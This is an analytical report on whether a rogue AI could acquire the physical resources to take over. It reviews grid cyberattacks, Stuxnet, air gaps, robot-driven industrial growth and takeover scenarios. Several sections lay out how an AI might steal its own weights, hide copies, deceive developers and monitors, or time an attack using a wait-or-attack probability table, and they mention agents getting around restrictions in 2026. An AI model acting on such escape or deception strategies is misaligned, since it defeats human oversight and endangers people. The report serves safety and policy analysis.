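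ExecutiveGov cites an official American account that the power was off for nearly six hours. The control systems took much longer to recover. Claims Journal (2016) reports that the companies were still working under constraints more than two months later.

A year after that attack, hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour with a program called Industroyer, which could send commands to the circuit breakers by itself. Cyber Security Hub describes a new version that the same group, Sandworm, used in 2022. Defenders stopped that attack, according to CBS News.

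Bombing has done more lasting harm to Ukraine's grid than cyberattacks have. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* says that Russia aimed most of its strikes at the transmission network, including large transformers that are hard to replace. A factory has to build a new transformer when a missile destroys one, whereas an engineer can close a breaker that a hacker has opened. The report cites operators' skill with manual controls as one reason the grid stood up well to cyberattacks.

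Software can also disable hardware. CyberScoop reports that hackers targeted 30 wind and solar farms in Poland in December 2025. They corrupted firmware, the basic software inside a device, according to World Game Workshop's *After major Poland energy grid cyberattack, CISA issues warning to U.S. audience*. A device with corrupted firmware may be useless until someone repairs or replaces it.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the clearest case of a program destroying machines. It changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran while showing the operators normal readings. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, far more than usual. Iran had 8,692 installed at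 the peak, according to the Christian Science Monitor, so it lost about one in nine.

Albright's institute later judged that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of enriched uranium. Iran Times quotes its conclusion that destroying centrifuges this way may be harder than people think. The institute added that Iran might have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges, which would have made each loss more serious. By October 2011, the plant was again getting about as much product from its uranium feed as it had in summer 2009, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2011).

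In all these cases the attackers stopped or broke things, and none gained a working power grid or water plant. A hacker who controls a pump through a network keeps control only until an employee unplugs the cable and turns the valve by hand. Controlling machines remotely is therefore much better for sabotage than for building up resources.

An AI could be far more dangerous than these hackers if it attacked thousands of sites at once. The 19 months of preparation in Ukraine were mostly skilled computer work, which AI systems are learning to do quickly and cheaply. Repairs would also take longer, because utilities have their own staff to turn valves but share the same few specialists and parts suppliers. No human attack has been large enough to show how a country would cope.

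### Air gaps and launch keys

Hackers cannot reach some equipment because it has an *air gap*, meaning no network connects it to the outside world. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues that even a very advanced AI would have no reliable way to cross an air gap. He expects the defences that countries have built against human hackers to limit an AI too. He also notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full cyber capabilities.

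Stuxnet reached Natanz even though the site had no internet connection. The worm could spread on USB drives, so someone probably carried it in. An AI that could persuade or pay one technician would have a similar way in. Air gaps are also less common than system owners believe. Censys cites the government's warning that suppliers sometimes install mobile modems that aren't listed in any inventory, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were wrong about which of their agents could reach the internet.

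Weisiger could accept all this, since his claim is about reliability. Whoever sends a program across an air gap can't easily see what it does or correct it, so the program has to contain the whole plan. Stuxnet's makers knew in detail which machines were on the other side. An AI could perhaps sabotage an isolated system in this way, but it couldn't run the system day after day.

Two of Weisiger's other arguments apply less well to an AI takeover. He points out that good opponents make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist sometimes loses and every bold plan is a gamble. But an AI with hidden copies might survive a loss. He also expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring attacks on the countries that own them, but he is thinking of one country using AI against another. Nuclear missiles can deter a government because it has cities to lose, whereas a rogue AI's computers could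 be in the defender's own cities.

Launching nuclear weapons still requires people. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and the officers in a missile launch centre have to check the order's codes and turn their keys together. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Since an AI can't turn the keys itself, its best chance of causing a launch would be to mislead the people who do.

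In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) argues that AI, like other information technology, has military effects only through hardware or infrastructure. But she thinks that using advanced AI to analyze early-warning data would very probably cause nuclear crises, because nobody could see how it reached its conclusions. A human in the chain of command is a safeguard only if that person is willing to doubt the system, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he was the officer on duty and a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He decided that it was a false alarm.

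### How much of a drone software controls

Armed forces have given software more control over drones than over nuclear weapons, though a person usually still chooses the target. On some drones used in Ukraine, the pilot picks a target and software flies the last stretch, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can search an area for enemy radars and attack one without a further order. American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

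Jamming has also led designers to build drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, so that their pilots can steer without radio. Dumbacher mentions Ukrainian fields covered in this cable. A drone on a cable is about as hard for an outside AI to take over as a tank with a crew, whereas an AI could take over a drone that flies itself just by changing its software or orders.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot safety laboratory, argue that a sufficiently automated army would allow a few people at the top to carry out a coup. A coup now needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, any of whom may refuse, as the troops in Moscow did in 1991. The argument is about human plotters, but an AI that had been given control of the weapons could also take power without soldiers' cooperation.

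Timothy B. Lee argues that people should keep AI systems away from weapons and key infrastructure. In a discussion of one of his articles at Understanding AI, he calls it "totally plausible" that humans would be in trouble if they put a hostile AI in charge of everything. A reader objected that people already follow instructions from computers. In the reader's example, an AI that took over the system directing what Amazon warehouse workers fetch and pack could have goods sent anywhere without the workers noticing. Lee found the example interesting but couldn't see how misdirecting parcels would lead to ruling the world.

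### What a data centre needs from people

Lee also argues that an AI would need people just to keep existing. Power lines and fibre-optic cables need repairs, servers fail, and trucks have to deliver parts. When he wrote, few if any robots had the agility and dexterity for such work.

The largest AI data centres now draw around a gigawatt, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. A site like that may have only a few hundred permanent staff, but it also depends on the people who produce and deliver its fuel, maintain the power stations and the grid, and repair the cooling. Its chips come from an even longer chain of suppliers. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview that TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, had more than 70,000 employees. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines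 that print the finest circuits.

Some of these dependencies are more urgent than others. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after six and a half years. The AI could also get more out of its remaining chips by improving its software. Shulman points out that better software can help every chip already running, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. Electricity is much more pressing, because a grid without operators could fail within days or even hours. An AI with its own solar panels, batteries and spare parts might last for years with little help, though with far less than a gigawatt of power.

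### The robots that exist

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots at work in 2024, or roughly one for every 800 workers in the world. Factories installed about 542,000 that year. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a few programmed movements at one spot on a production line, so they couldn't repair a substation. Humanoid robots are better suited to places built for people, but by industry estimates companies shipped little more than 10,000 of them in 2025.

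Robots' ability to handle objects has improved more than one would expect from the number of robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Alt and colleagues describe a model, π0.5, that works in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. But they also cite tests in which models trained on large collections of robot data failed at unfamiliar tasks and did worse with new objects. Mistakes matter more when handling high-voltage cables than when folding laundry, because they may destroy both the robot and the cable.

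Binder thinks robot hardware is already good enough and only the control is missing. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later arms have built structures under the sea and performed surgery. A machine with a competent operator can therefore do skilled work, and an AI able to do every remote job a person can do could be that operator. This is a good argument about the long run, but it doesn't show how to make cheap arms that work all day for years without breaking. Surgical robots also have a human team around them.

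Sean Lavelle, a US Navy officer writing for the Modern War Institute, expects factories to remain the bottleneck even if intelligence becomes abundant. An AI might design a missile very quickly, but someone would have to find the materials, hire skilled workers, reconfigure the production line and test the result. Lavelle recommends that the United States build flexible factories and many more unmanned vehicles now, so that they are ready when the software catches up. Building them would also remove much of the bottleneck for an AI that later gained control of them.

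### How fast robots could build robots

Binder, who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate of how fast an economy could grow without human workers. He assumes that AI can already do all the cognitive work that humans do, but that it invents nothing new. He then uses a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, which records what each industry buys from every other. In the standard notation, an economy that puts all its surplus into growth satisfies

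$$x = Ax + gBx$$

Here x lists each industry's yearly output and g is the growth rate. For each unit of output, A gives what the industries use up (materials, electricity, worn-out machines) and B gives the machines and buildings they need. Everything the economy makes either gets used up or becomes new capacity.

With only one industry, the growth rate is (1 − A)/B. Suppose that a robot industry uses up half its output and needs equipment worth 70% of a year's output. It then grows at a continuous rate of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71 a year, and doubles in just under 12 months. Binder's calculation does the same thing with the US government's figures for 402 industries in 2017:

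| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Nearly all surplus goes into growth | about 1 year |
| The same, with delays for construction | well under 2 years |
| Half of output goes into growth | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |

The present economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because a new factory is of little use without workers. If factories could also build robots to do the work, a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. The robots needn't be especially cheap. In Binder's model, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips hardly changes the growth rate, since they are a small part of total output.

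Shulman argued similarly in his interview with Patel that car factories could switch to making robots, and that the number of robots might then double in a year or less. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, go further. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without people, and finally factories build things atom by atom. They discuss a case for output doubling every week. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose factory that works atom by atom, so that estimate is much less well supported than Binder's, which uses only existing methods.

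### Mines, permits and a slow start

Even Binder's economy would take years to get going. He calculates that electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, because existing factories staffed by people would build the first robots. Going from 10,000 humanoids to a billion takes about 17 doublings, and people would do the work for many of the early ones.

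Binder argues that much more expensive minerals would slow growth only a little, because mining is only about 1% of output, and that only cheap oil would run short. But an input that makes up a small share of costs can still be hard to increase. A new mine often takes more than a decade to open, and a factory that lacks one metal can't make up for it with more of another. In 2025, buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of several years even though they were willing to pay. Binder's model allows for construction delays, but an average delay may not reflect the few items that hold up everything else.

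Some tasks might also be impossible to automate. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That works for the economy as a whole, but an AI trying to do without people would still need them for that one task.

Governments could choose to remove permit requirements. Binder thinks some would, because a country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer than its neighbours within a few years. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder for Forethought in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and according to Forethought's summary, Binder expects roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. A forum user who reposted the interview objected that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

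Lee thinks an AI that had to build its army without permission would fail, even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The factory's workers would realise what they were building, and some would tell the government. Building on a remote island would require a port and an airport first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small workshops around the world might produce plenty of small arms, but Lee doubts that these could win a global war.

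Lee is persuasive about secret factories, and Binder doesn't contradict him. Binder's doubling times apply to an economy that governments and investors have chosen to build, with the robots in plain view. An AI could benefit from that growth if it ran the factories with people's approval, but it couldn't expand as fast in hiding. Fast industrial growth would therefore help an AI gain physical resources mainly if people had put it in charge of the factories.

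### Doing harm and living without people

An AI needs far fewer resources to do damage than to survive the damage. A few hackers with no factories of their own blacked out parts of Ukraine. To survive the collapse of the grid, an AI would need its own power, spare parts and machines to do the repairs, and eventually a way to make chips. An AI that didn't care whether it survived, or that was following the orders of a person who didn't, would need only enough resources to do the damage, so depending on people for its survival would not deter it.

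An AI that wanted lasting control would have a reason to keep the electricity supply running, but it might not have to replace the human workers who do this. In the Second World War, German occupiers kept French factories and railways running largely with French staff, who needed their wages and feared punishment. An AI with decisive power over people might do the same. This could still be a takeover as defined here, which requires only that humans can't reverse it. Dependence on human workers is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that an AI would soon kill everyone than to doubt that it could take control. The workers would still have some power, as French railwaymen did when they sabotaged trains.

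One of Lee's readers proposed keeping that power by banning robots that can do what only people can do now, so that computers would always need humans to maintain them. Another suggested a milder rule that repair robots take orders only from an on-site operator, who could run up to ten of them. The first reader replied that it is easier to see whether a robot has dexterous hands than whether it has a hidden wireless connection. A ban would therefore be easier to enforce, but it would also give up most of the wealth that Binder describes, and every country would have to resist the temptation to build such robots.

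Without such a rule, the dependence may gradually reverse, so that people rely on the machines. Alt and colleagues note that companies have already redesigned warehouses and ports around machines, and that people who stop doing a job lose the practical knowledge needed to resume it. They add that switching off a fleet of robots could mean sending someone to each warehouse, hospital and home that has one. South St. Paul kept its water running because its staff could still work the system by hand. A plant built for robots might have no handles on its valves and no one on site who knows how to run it manually.

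## What takeover scenarios assume about resources

No AI takeover has happened yet, so debates about whether one could happen rely on imagined scenarios. People usually sort these scenarios by what humans did wrong. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for example, distinguishes people turning a very powerful AI into a weapon from people losing control of one. For the resource argument, it is more useful to sort them by where the AI gets its resources. In some scenarios the AI starts with almost nothing and acquires resources, in others it finds a weapon that makes an army unnecessary, and in others people hand them over.

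### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay for Cold Takes describes a takeover that doesn't require superintelligence. He supposes someone builds an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, about as well. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it would already have the hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

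Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times as many as the people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and do research on running more copies with the hardware they had.

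Karnofsky was imagining an AI built around 2036. Epoch AI estimated that one of the largest training runs of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 2,000 times less than he assumed. By his method, that much computing could run only about 160,000 copies for a year.

Counting chips gives a higher figure. If a chip and its cooling use 2 kilowatts, and the chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a one-gigawatt data centre would have 500,000 chips and could run five million copies. However, running copies of the best models appears to be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at the Zero Energy cyber range cost about $11 an hour. At that price, one copy would cost about $96,000 a year and a million copies $96 billion. Some of this is presumably OpenAI's profit, and prices may fall, but an AI that had to cover its own costs couldn't outnumber people at present.

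Even 300 million copies would be running on a company's hardware and doing the company's work. Karnofsky accepts that if people realised what the AIs were planning, they could attack or shut down the few places with most of the servers. His AIs therefore need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can safely run servers, do research and build weapons. He suggests several ways to get one:

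- Human allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names. The AIs might win them over with deception, threats or a promise of good treatment after the takeover.
- The AIs could exploit security holes in the company's own computers, so that they seemed to be working for the company while working for themselves.
- If AIs already operated drones and other weapons, they could defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government that would protect them.

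The secret headquarters is the weakest step. Based on the chip figures above, each copy needs about 200 watts. A thousand copies would need 200 kilowatts, which a rented building could supply without attracting attention. A hundred million would need 20 gigawatts, more than the Netherlands uses on average. An AI therefore probably couldn't keep its headquarters secret while running an enormous number of copies.

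Karnofsky replies that the AIs could split up among many sites, perhaps some of them underground, and that the authorities might know about a headquarters without realising how dangerous it was. This is plausible for a few thousand copies. But that many skilled workers would only match the workforce of a medium-sized company, and they would still have to produce weapons somewhere. Timothy B. Lee's objections to secret factories apply equally to them.

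Karnofsky also compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He is probably right that we should worry about such people. But these people would have their own planet, and nobody on Earth could switch off their electricity.

Running fewer AIs wouldn't necessarily remove the danger. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman's description of a cautious world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If human-level AI used only a tiny share of the world's computers, one escaped copy could hack or rent some of the rest and face little competition for them. The copy might look to observers like a group of people renting servers to trade shares, so cloud companies have good reason to check who their customers are.

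### From a stolen copy to self-copying factories

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI called Sable that also begins on a company's computers. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the story. Sable gets round its safety restrictions, steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody is monitoring. It gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and improves itself until it is a true superintelligence. Then it invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

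Factories that copy themselves would let Sable build an industrial base without anyone's permission, which Karnofsky's AIs have no way to do. If the factories doubled every week, they could grow from a millionth of humanity's resources to matching them in about 20 weeks. The scenario therefore depends heavily on whether Sable could invent such factories, and on how many experiments that would take.

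Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could work quickly. It could simulate chemistry and learn more than human scientists have from existing data. It could design its machines with enough margin for error to work despite remaining uncertainties, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods might speed up research a great deal, but doubts that they would make such an invention easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than humans.

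A safety margin is sensible, but it is much less useful against an effect the designer hasn't thought of. Engineers make bridges stronger than they expect to need, and they know which forces act on a bridge. Nobody has ever built anything like Sable's factories, so their designer could miss an effect that the margin doesn't cover.

Kraus also finds the people in the story implausible. By the end of its training, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics. Yet its developers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its cyberattacks, and nobody suspects an AI when it starts a plague that lasts for years.

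The incidents of 2026 support Kraus on most of this. Since the Hugging Face attack, an investigator who found a strange break-in would probably consider an AI agent early on. Sable's victims could realistically miss a break-in, as real organisations did in 2026, but it is much less realistic that the whole world would go years without suspecting an AI.

Kraus adds that people could make every step harder by guarding model weights, tightening security at laboratories and using cheap AIs to monitor capable ones. If better security lowered the AI's chance of succeeding at each of six steps from 90% to 60%, its chance of completing all six would fall from 53% to 5%.

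This arithmetic understates the risk if the AI has other plans to fall back on. But most such plans require the AI to get a copy of itself running where its owners can't switch it off. Preventing that would block many plans at once, including ones nobody has thought of.

### A weapon instead of an army

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change as possible means, and set aside whether an AI would want to use them.

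They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all 12,000 or more of them, because people are so numerous and spread out. They considered engineered disease a plausible threat, but one that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. The AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but an AI might make the planet uninhabitable by having factories produce far more powerful greenhouse gases, if it could hide this from international monitors.

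The team found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without human support

The team judges that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. The objective is about motive, while the other three are about resources or conversion. The last is probably the hardest, because the AI would have to complete the takeover after losing the people who kept its electricity running.

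*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sketches a scenario in which an AI gets around this by hacking humanoid robots, using them to spread biological weapons and then rebuilding the infrastructure over periods far longer than a human life. Software can wait that long, but the chips it runs on wear out, so the robots would have to be good enough to keep some computers running from the first day.

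Killing everyone is also much harder than taking over, as the Existential Risk Observatory argues against RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had gained control in this way could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted, including causing human extinction.

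RAND deliberately limited its study to extinction, so it offers little evidence about takeover. The Rotterdam example leaves out the German army. When the Dutch surrendered after the city was bombed in 1940, Germany had troops in their country and could bomb another city the next day. An AI with only one terrible weapon could kill a great many people, but it would still need soldiers, machines or frightened officials to make the survivors obey.

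The AI might do better to threaten to use the weapon. Karnofsky suggests that an AI headquarters could become dangerous enough for governments to leave it alone, as they do some small countries. This could work, since governments have tolerated a nuclear-armed North Korea for years to avoid a war. But the AI would have to reveal itself to make the threat, and governments would then look for a way to disarm it.

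*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction through catastrophe separately from the transfer of authority to AI. Anyone who predicts such an extinction has to explain why people couldn't intervene, adapt or recover. Authority could pass to AI systems without any disaster, and it would then matter whether people still had a realistic way to take it back.

### When people supply the tanks

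*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is the best-known scenario in which people supply the resources. In the darker of its two endings, an American company uses AI to speed up its own research while a Chinese rival is only months behind. Staff find evidence that their most advanced system is pursuing goals of its own, but the company keeps using it for fear of losing the race. The system then designs a successor loyal to it. The successor gives the government excellent advice, and people gradually trust it with more.

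The United States and China both set up special zones where AIs run robot factories. The two countries' AIs secretly cooperate, and they kill humanity with a biological weapon only after the robots can run the economy without people.

Governments give this AI land and permits, and people build the first robots, so it doesn't have to steal tanks or hide factories. Binder's estimates of industrial growth therefore apply to this scenario, rather than Lee's objections to secret factories. The scenario allows only about two years for the robot economy to grow, while Binder expects electricity generation alone to take about four years to double. Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume that superintelligent AI would invent better methods, a possibility Binder leaves out.

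The hardest task for this AI is to keep people's trust for those two years. It has to deceive its developers, its users and any other AI systems that monitor it, and one convincing piece of evidence might turn people against it. In the story, the company already has such evidence and ignores it. Companies don't always ignore such evidence. OpenAI stopped its models after the Hugging Face attack, though it had no enemy army to worry about.

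Governments that fear a rival may hand more over to AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would speed up the automation of warfare and leave people less time to make decisions. A country falling behind might be tempted to break a promise to keep humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, designed to help launch missiles if its leaders were dead, is a precedent.

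Machines that people buy for ordinary reasons could become weapons. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots might be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if owners applied them properly. Owners of industrial controllers have often failed to apply such practices properly.

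*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a handover of power to AI that nobody plots. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems filled most of these roles more cheaply, the people in charge would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would have little to fear from a strike. Companies that grew rich through automation could also lobby for laws that encouraged more of it.

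In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a contributor to the work on gradual disempowerment contrasts this process with a sudden "rogue AI" event, which might at least unite people against the AI. In the gradual version, each step saves money or improves a service, and there is no obvious moment to refuse.

The least convincing part is that people couldn't reverse the process. They would still own the companies and, in democracies, elect the governments. Voters have taken railways back from private owners and supported breaking up monopolies. But ownership gives people control only if courts and police enforce it, and the longer people went without doing a job, the harder it would be to take it back. The owners of the AI systems might also keep control while everyone else lost it, which would be grim but wouldn't be an AI takeover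 as defined here.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, has the same complication, because the person who takes power in it is human. The report considers three dangers: military AI systems might be loyal to a leader rather than to the law, someone might build secret loyalties into a system that others trust, and a small group might have sole access to the most capable AI. The plotters wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the rest of the army didn't intervene. This fits Singh's finding that officers try to join the winner.

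If the AI stays obedient, the result is a dictatorship. It becomes an AI takeover if the system that runs the army has goals of its own, or if the dictator comes to depend on it for everything. He would then be unusually weak, because he would have got rid of the officers and soldiers who might have helped him switch it off.

The resource argument is weakest against these scenarios because the AI or its human ally has the military hardware, so anyone who accepts the argument should expect the AI to win.

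*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it* argues that as AI becomes more autonomous, it gives its users less power and takes more for itself. This is too strong as a general rule, since an autonomous system that shared its owner's goals would still serve its owner. But it reasonably describes what happens when the owner can no longer check or overrule the system.

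### Limiting power instead of capability

If AI is dangerous because people hand it resources, they could hand over less. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend a version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They also divide "intelligence" into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), much as this report separates intelligence from resources.

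Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more human work to consist of directing AI. They propose to keep it that way by limiting what each system can do without permission, monitoring it and building in automatic cut-offs. They also doubt that anyone would put an untested system in charge of something important, because it would first have to work reliably in less important jobs.

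This is the best answer to the handover scenarios because it addresses the step they all depend on. It also doesn't require knowing what a superintelligent AI wants, because an AI that can't move money, give orders to machines or copy itself has little power, whatever its goals are.

However, success in small jobs is weak evidence that an AI can be trusted with a big one if it may be waiting for that job to misbehave, just as embezzlers usually have years of good references. Testing can reveal incompetence, but an AI that understood the tests would have good reason to pass them.

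Competition is another problem, because a company that makes people approve every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules and legal liability to slow adoption. This seems right for nuclear power stations and hospitals, but less likely for software companies or an army that is losing a war.

The incidents of 2026 also make it harder to separate power from capability. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers because they were good at finding ways around restrictions. A limit on an AI's power has to hold against that AI, so limits need to improve as models do. Limiting power may still be easier than limiting capability, but it won't work if capability grows much faster than security.

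### Could an AI stay hidden until it could win?

titotal, who ran the chess experiment, expects people to discover dangerous AIs early. In *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* (2022), titotal argues that the first very capable systems will have bugs and blind spots, as all complicated software does. An AI could be brilliant at physics and badly wrong about politics, so it might attack when it had no chance. In *AGI Battle Royale* (2022), titotal adds that an AI with a slow plan for world domination would have to worry about every new AI with a different goal. It would be under pressure to act before it was ready, and a failed attempt would put people on their guard.

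The usual reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would foresee all this and stay hidden until it could win. Karnofsky compares such an AI to a population on the verge of a revolution, in which people mostly avoid doomed attacks on their government, then rise up quickly when they see a chance to succeed together. He expects some AIs to be caught stealing or lying, but doubts that these warnings would make the world stop using AI. The events of 2026 have so far matched this prediction fairly well, since developers paused some of their work but nobody stopped using AI.

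Whether waiting makes sense depends on how fast the AI's chances improve compared with the risk that someone finds or replaces it. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success today, 20% in a year and 40% in two years. The chance that it is still running and then succeeds is as follows:

| Chance of discovery or replacement each year | Act now | Wait one year | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 14% | 20% |
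| 60% | 10% | 8% | 6% |

If an AI has a 30% chance of being replaced each year, it does best to wait. At 60%, it does best to attack at once, even though people are still very likely to defeat it. A 60% chance isn't absurd, because developers often replace a model within a year or two. The AI in *AI 2027* avoids this problem by designing its own successor, so developers would be wise not to let a model train the next one without close supervision.

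An AI also has to be able to hide. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that an AI that is good at breaking in isn't necessarily good at hiding, though people can study only the agents they have caught. A capable AI might therefore hide until it could win, but this is unproven, and the AI would have to hide well, judge its own chances accurately and be safe from replacement.

Discovery would not be enough if people couldn't act on it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran with analysts and current and former US officials, who played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack had hit robots, drones, self-driving vehicles and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but nobody knew who was behind it.

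The participants wanted different responses depending on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they thought the United States should prepare to counter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. It couldn't do both, so an AI could gain a lot of time by making its attack look Chinese.

A week later in the story, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether the government could shut them down. Private companies owned the machines, and many of the robots might have come from abroad.

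RAND assumed that the agents had already spread before the second meeting began, so the exercises don't show that an AI could get that far. But they do show that humans can own nearly everything and still be unable to use it together at short notice. In contest-model terms, the participants could commit only a small part of their country's resources. They asked for backup systems, secure communications and a plan written before any attack, all of which would increase that share.

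*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options for countering an AI that has already spread around the world: a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and a specialised AI to hunt down the rogue one. None is sure to work, and all could do serious damage. Humans have the resources to destroy the computers an AI runs on, but doing so could also disable the computers that hospitals and water companies use.

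### Threatening the data centres

It would be far easier to stop a dangerous AI before it left the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments will threaten to do this to one another's AI projects. Rivals would have good reason to sabotage a country's attempt to build superintelligence first, because that country might dominate them or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

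They describe a series of increasingly serious measures. A government might begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its training or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the cooling system or a nearby power station. It could eventually bomb the data centre or threaten something unrelated to AI, though they think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

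The developer couldn't easily protect itself. An above-ground data centre can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and expanding it tenfold later would be prohibitively hard. Spies and hackers could still get in.

This policy applies the resource argument. Humans have missiles and power switches, while an AI needs a huge building full of chips, which anyone can find. The argument works best in this setting because the AI is in a known place and may not have finished training.

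That advantage shrinks after training. On the figures used above, a thousand copies of an AI that needed a gigawatt site for training could run in a rented building. A government that waited for proof of danger might bomb the data centre when a copy was already elsewhere, but acting sooner might start a war over a harmless project.

Governments would also have to know which projects were dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that estimates of a system's capabilities are often wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, clear warnings about what would lead to an attack, and data centres far from cities. These measures would make a mistake less likely and less deadly, but they require cooperation between countries that are threatening to sabotage each other.

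Sabotage is even less effective against a gradual handover. A government is unlikely to bomb data centres that run its own banks, hospitals and army, and it would have no clear moment to act. If its generals relied on an AI to identify the dangerous data centre, the AI would influence which one they attacked.

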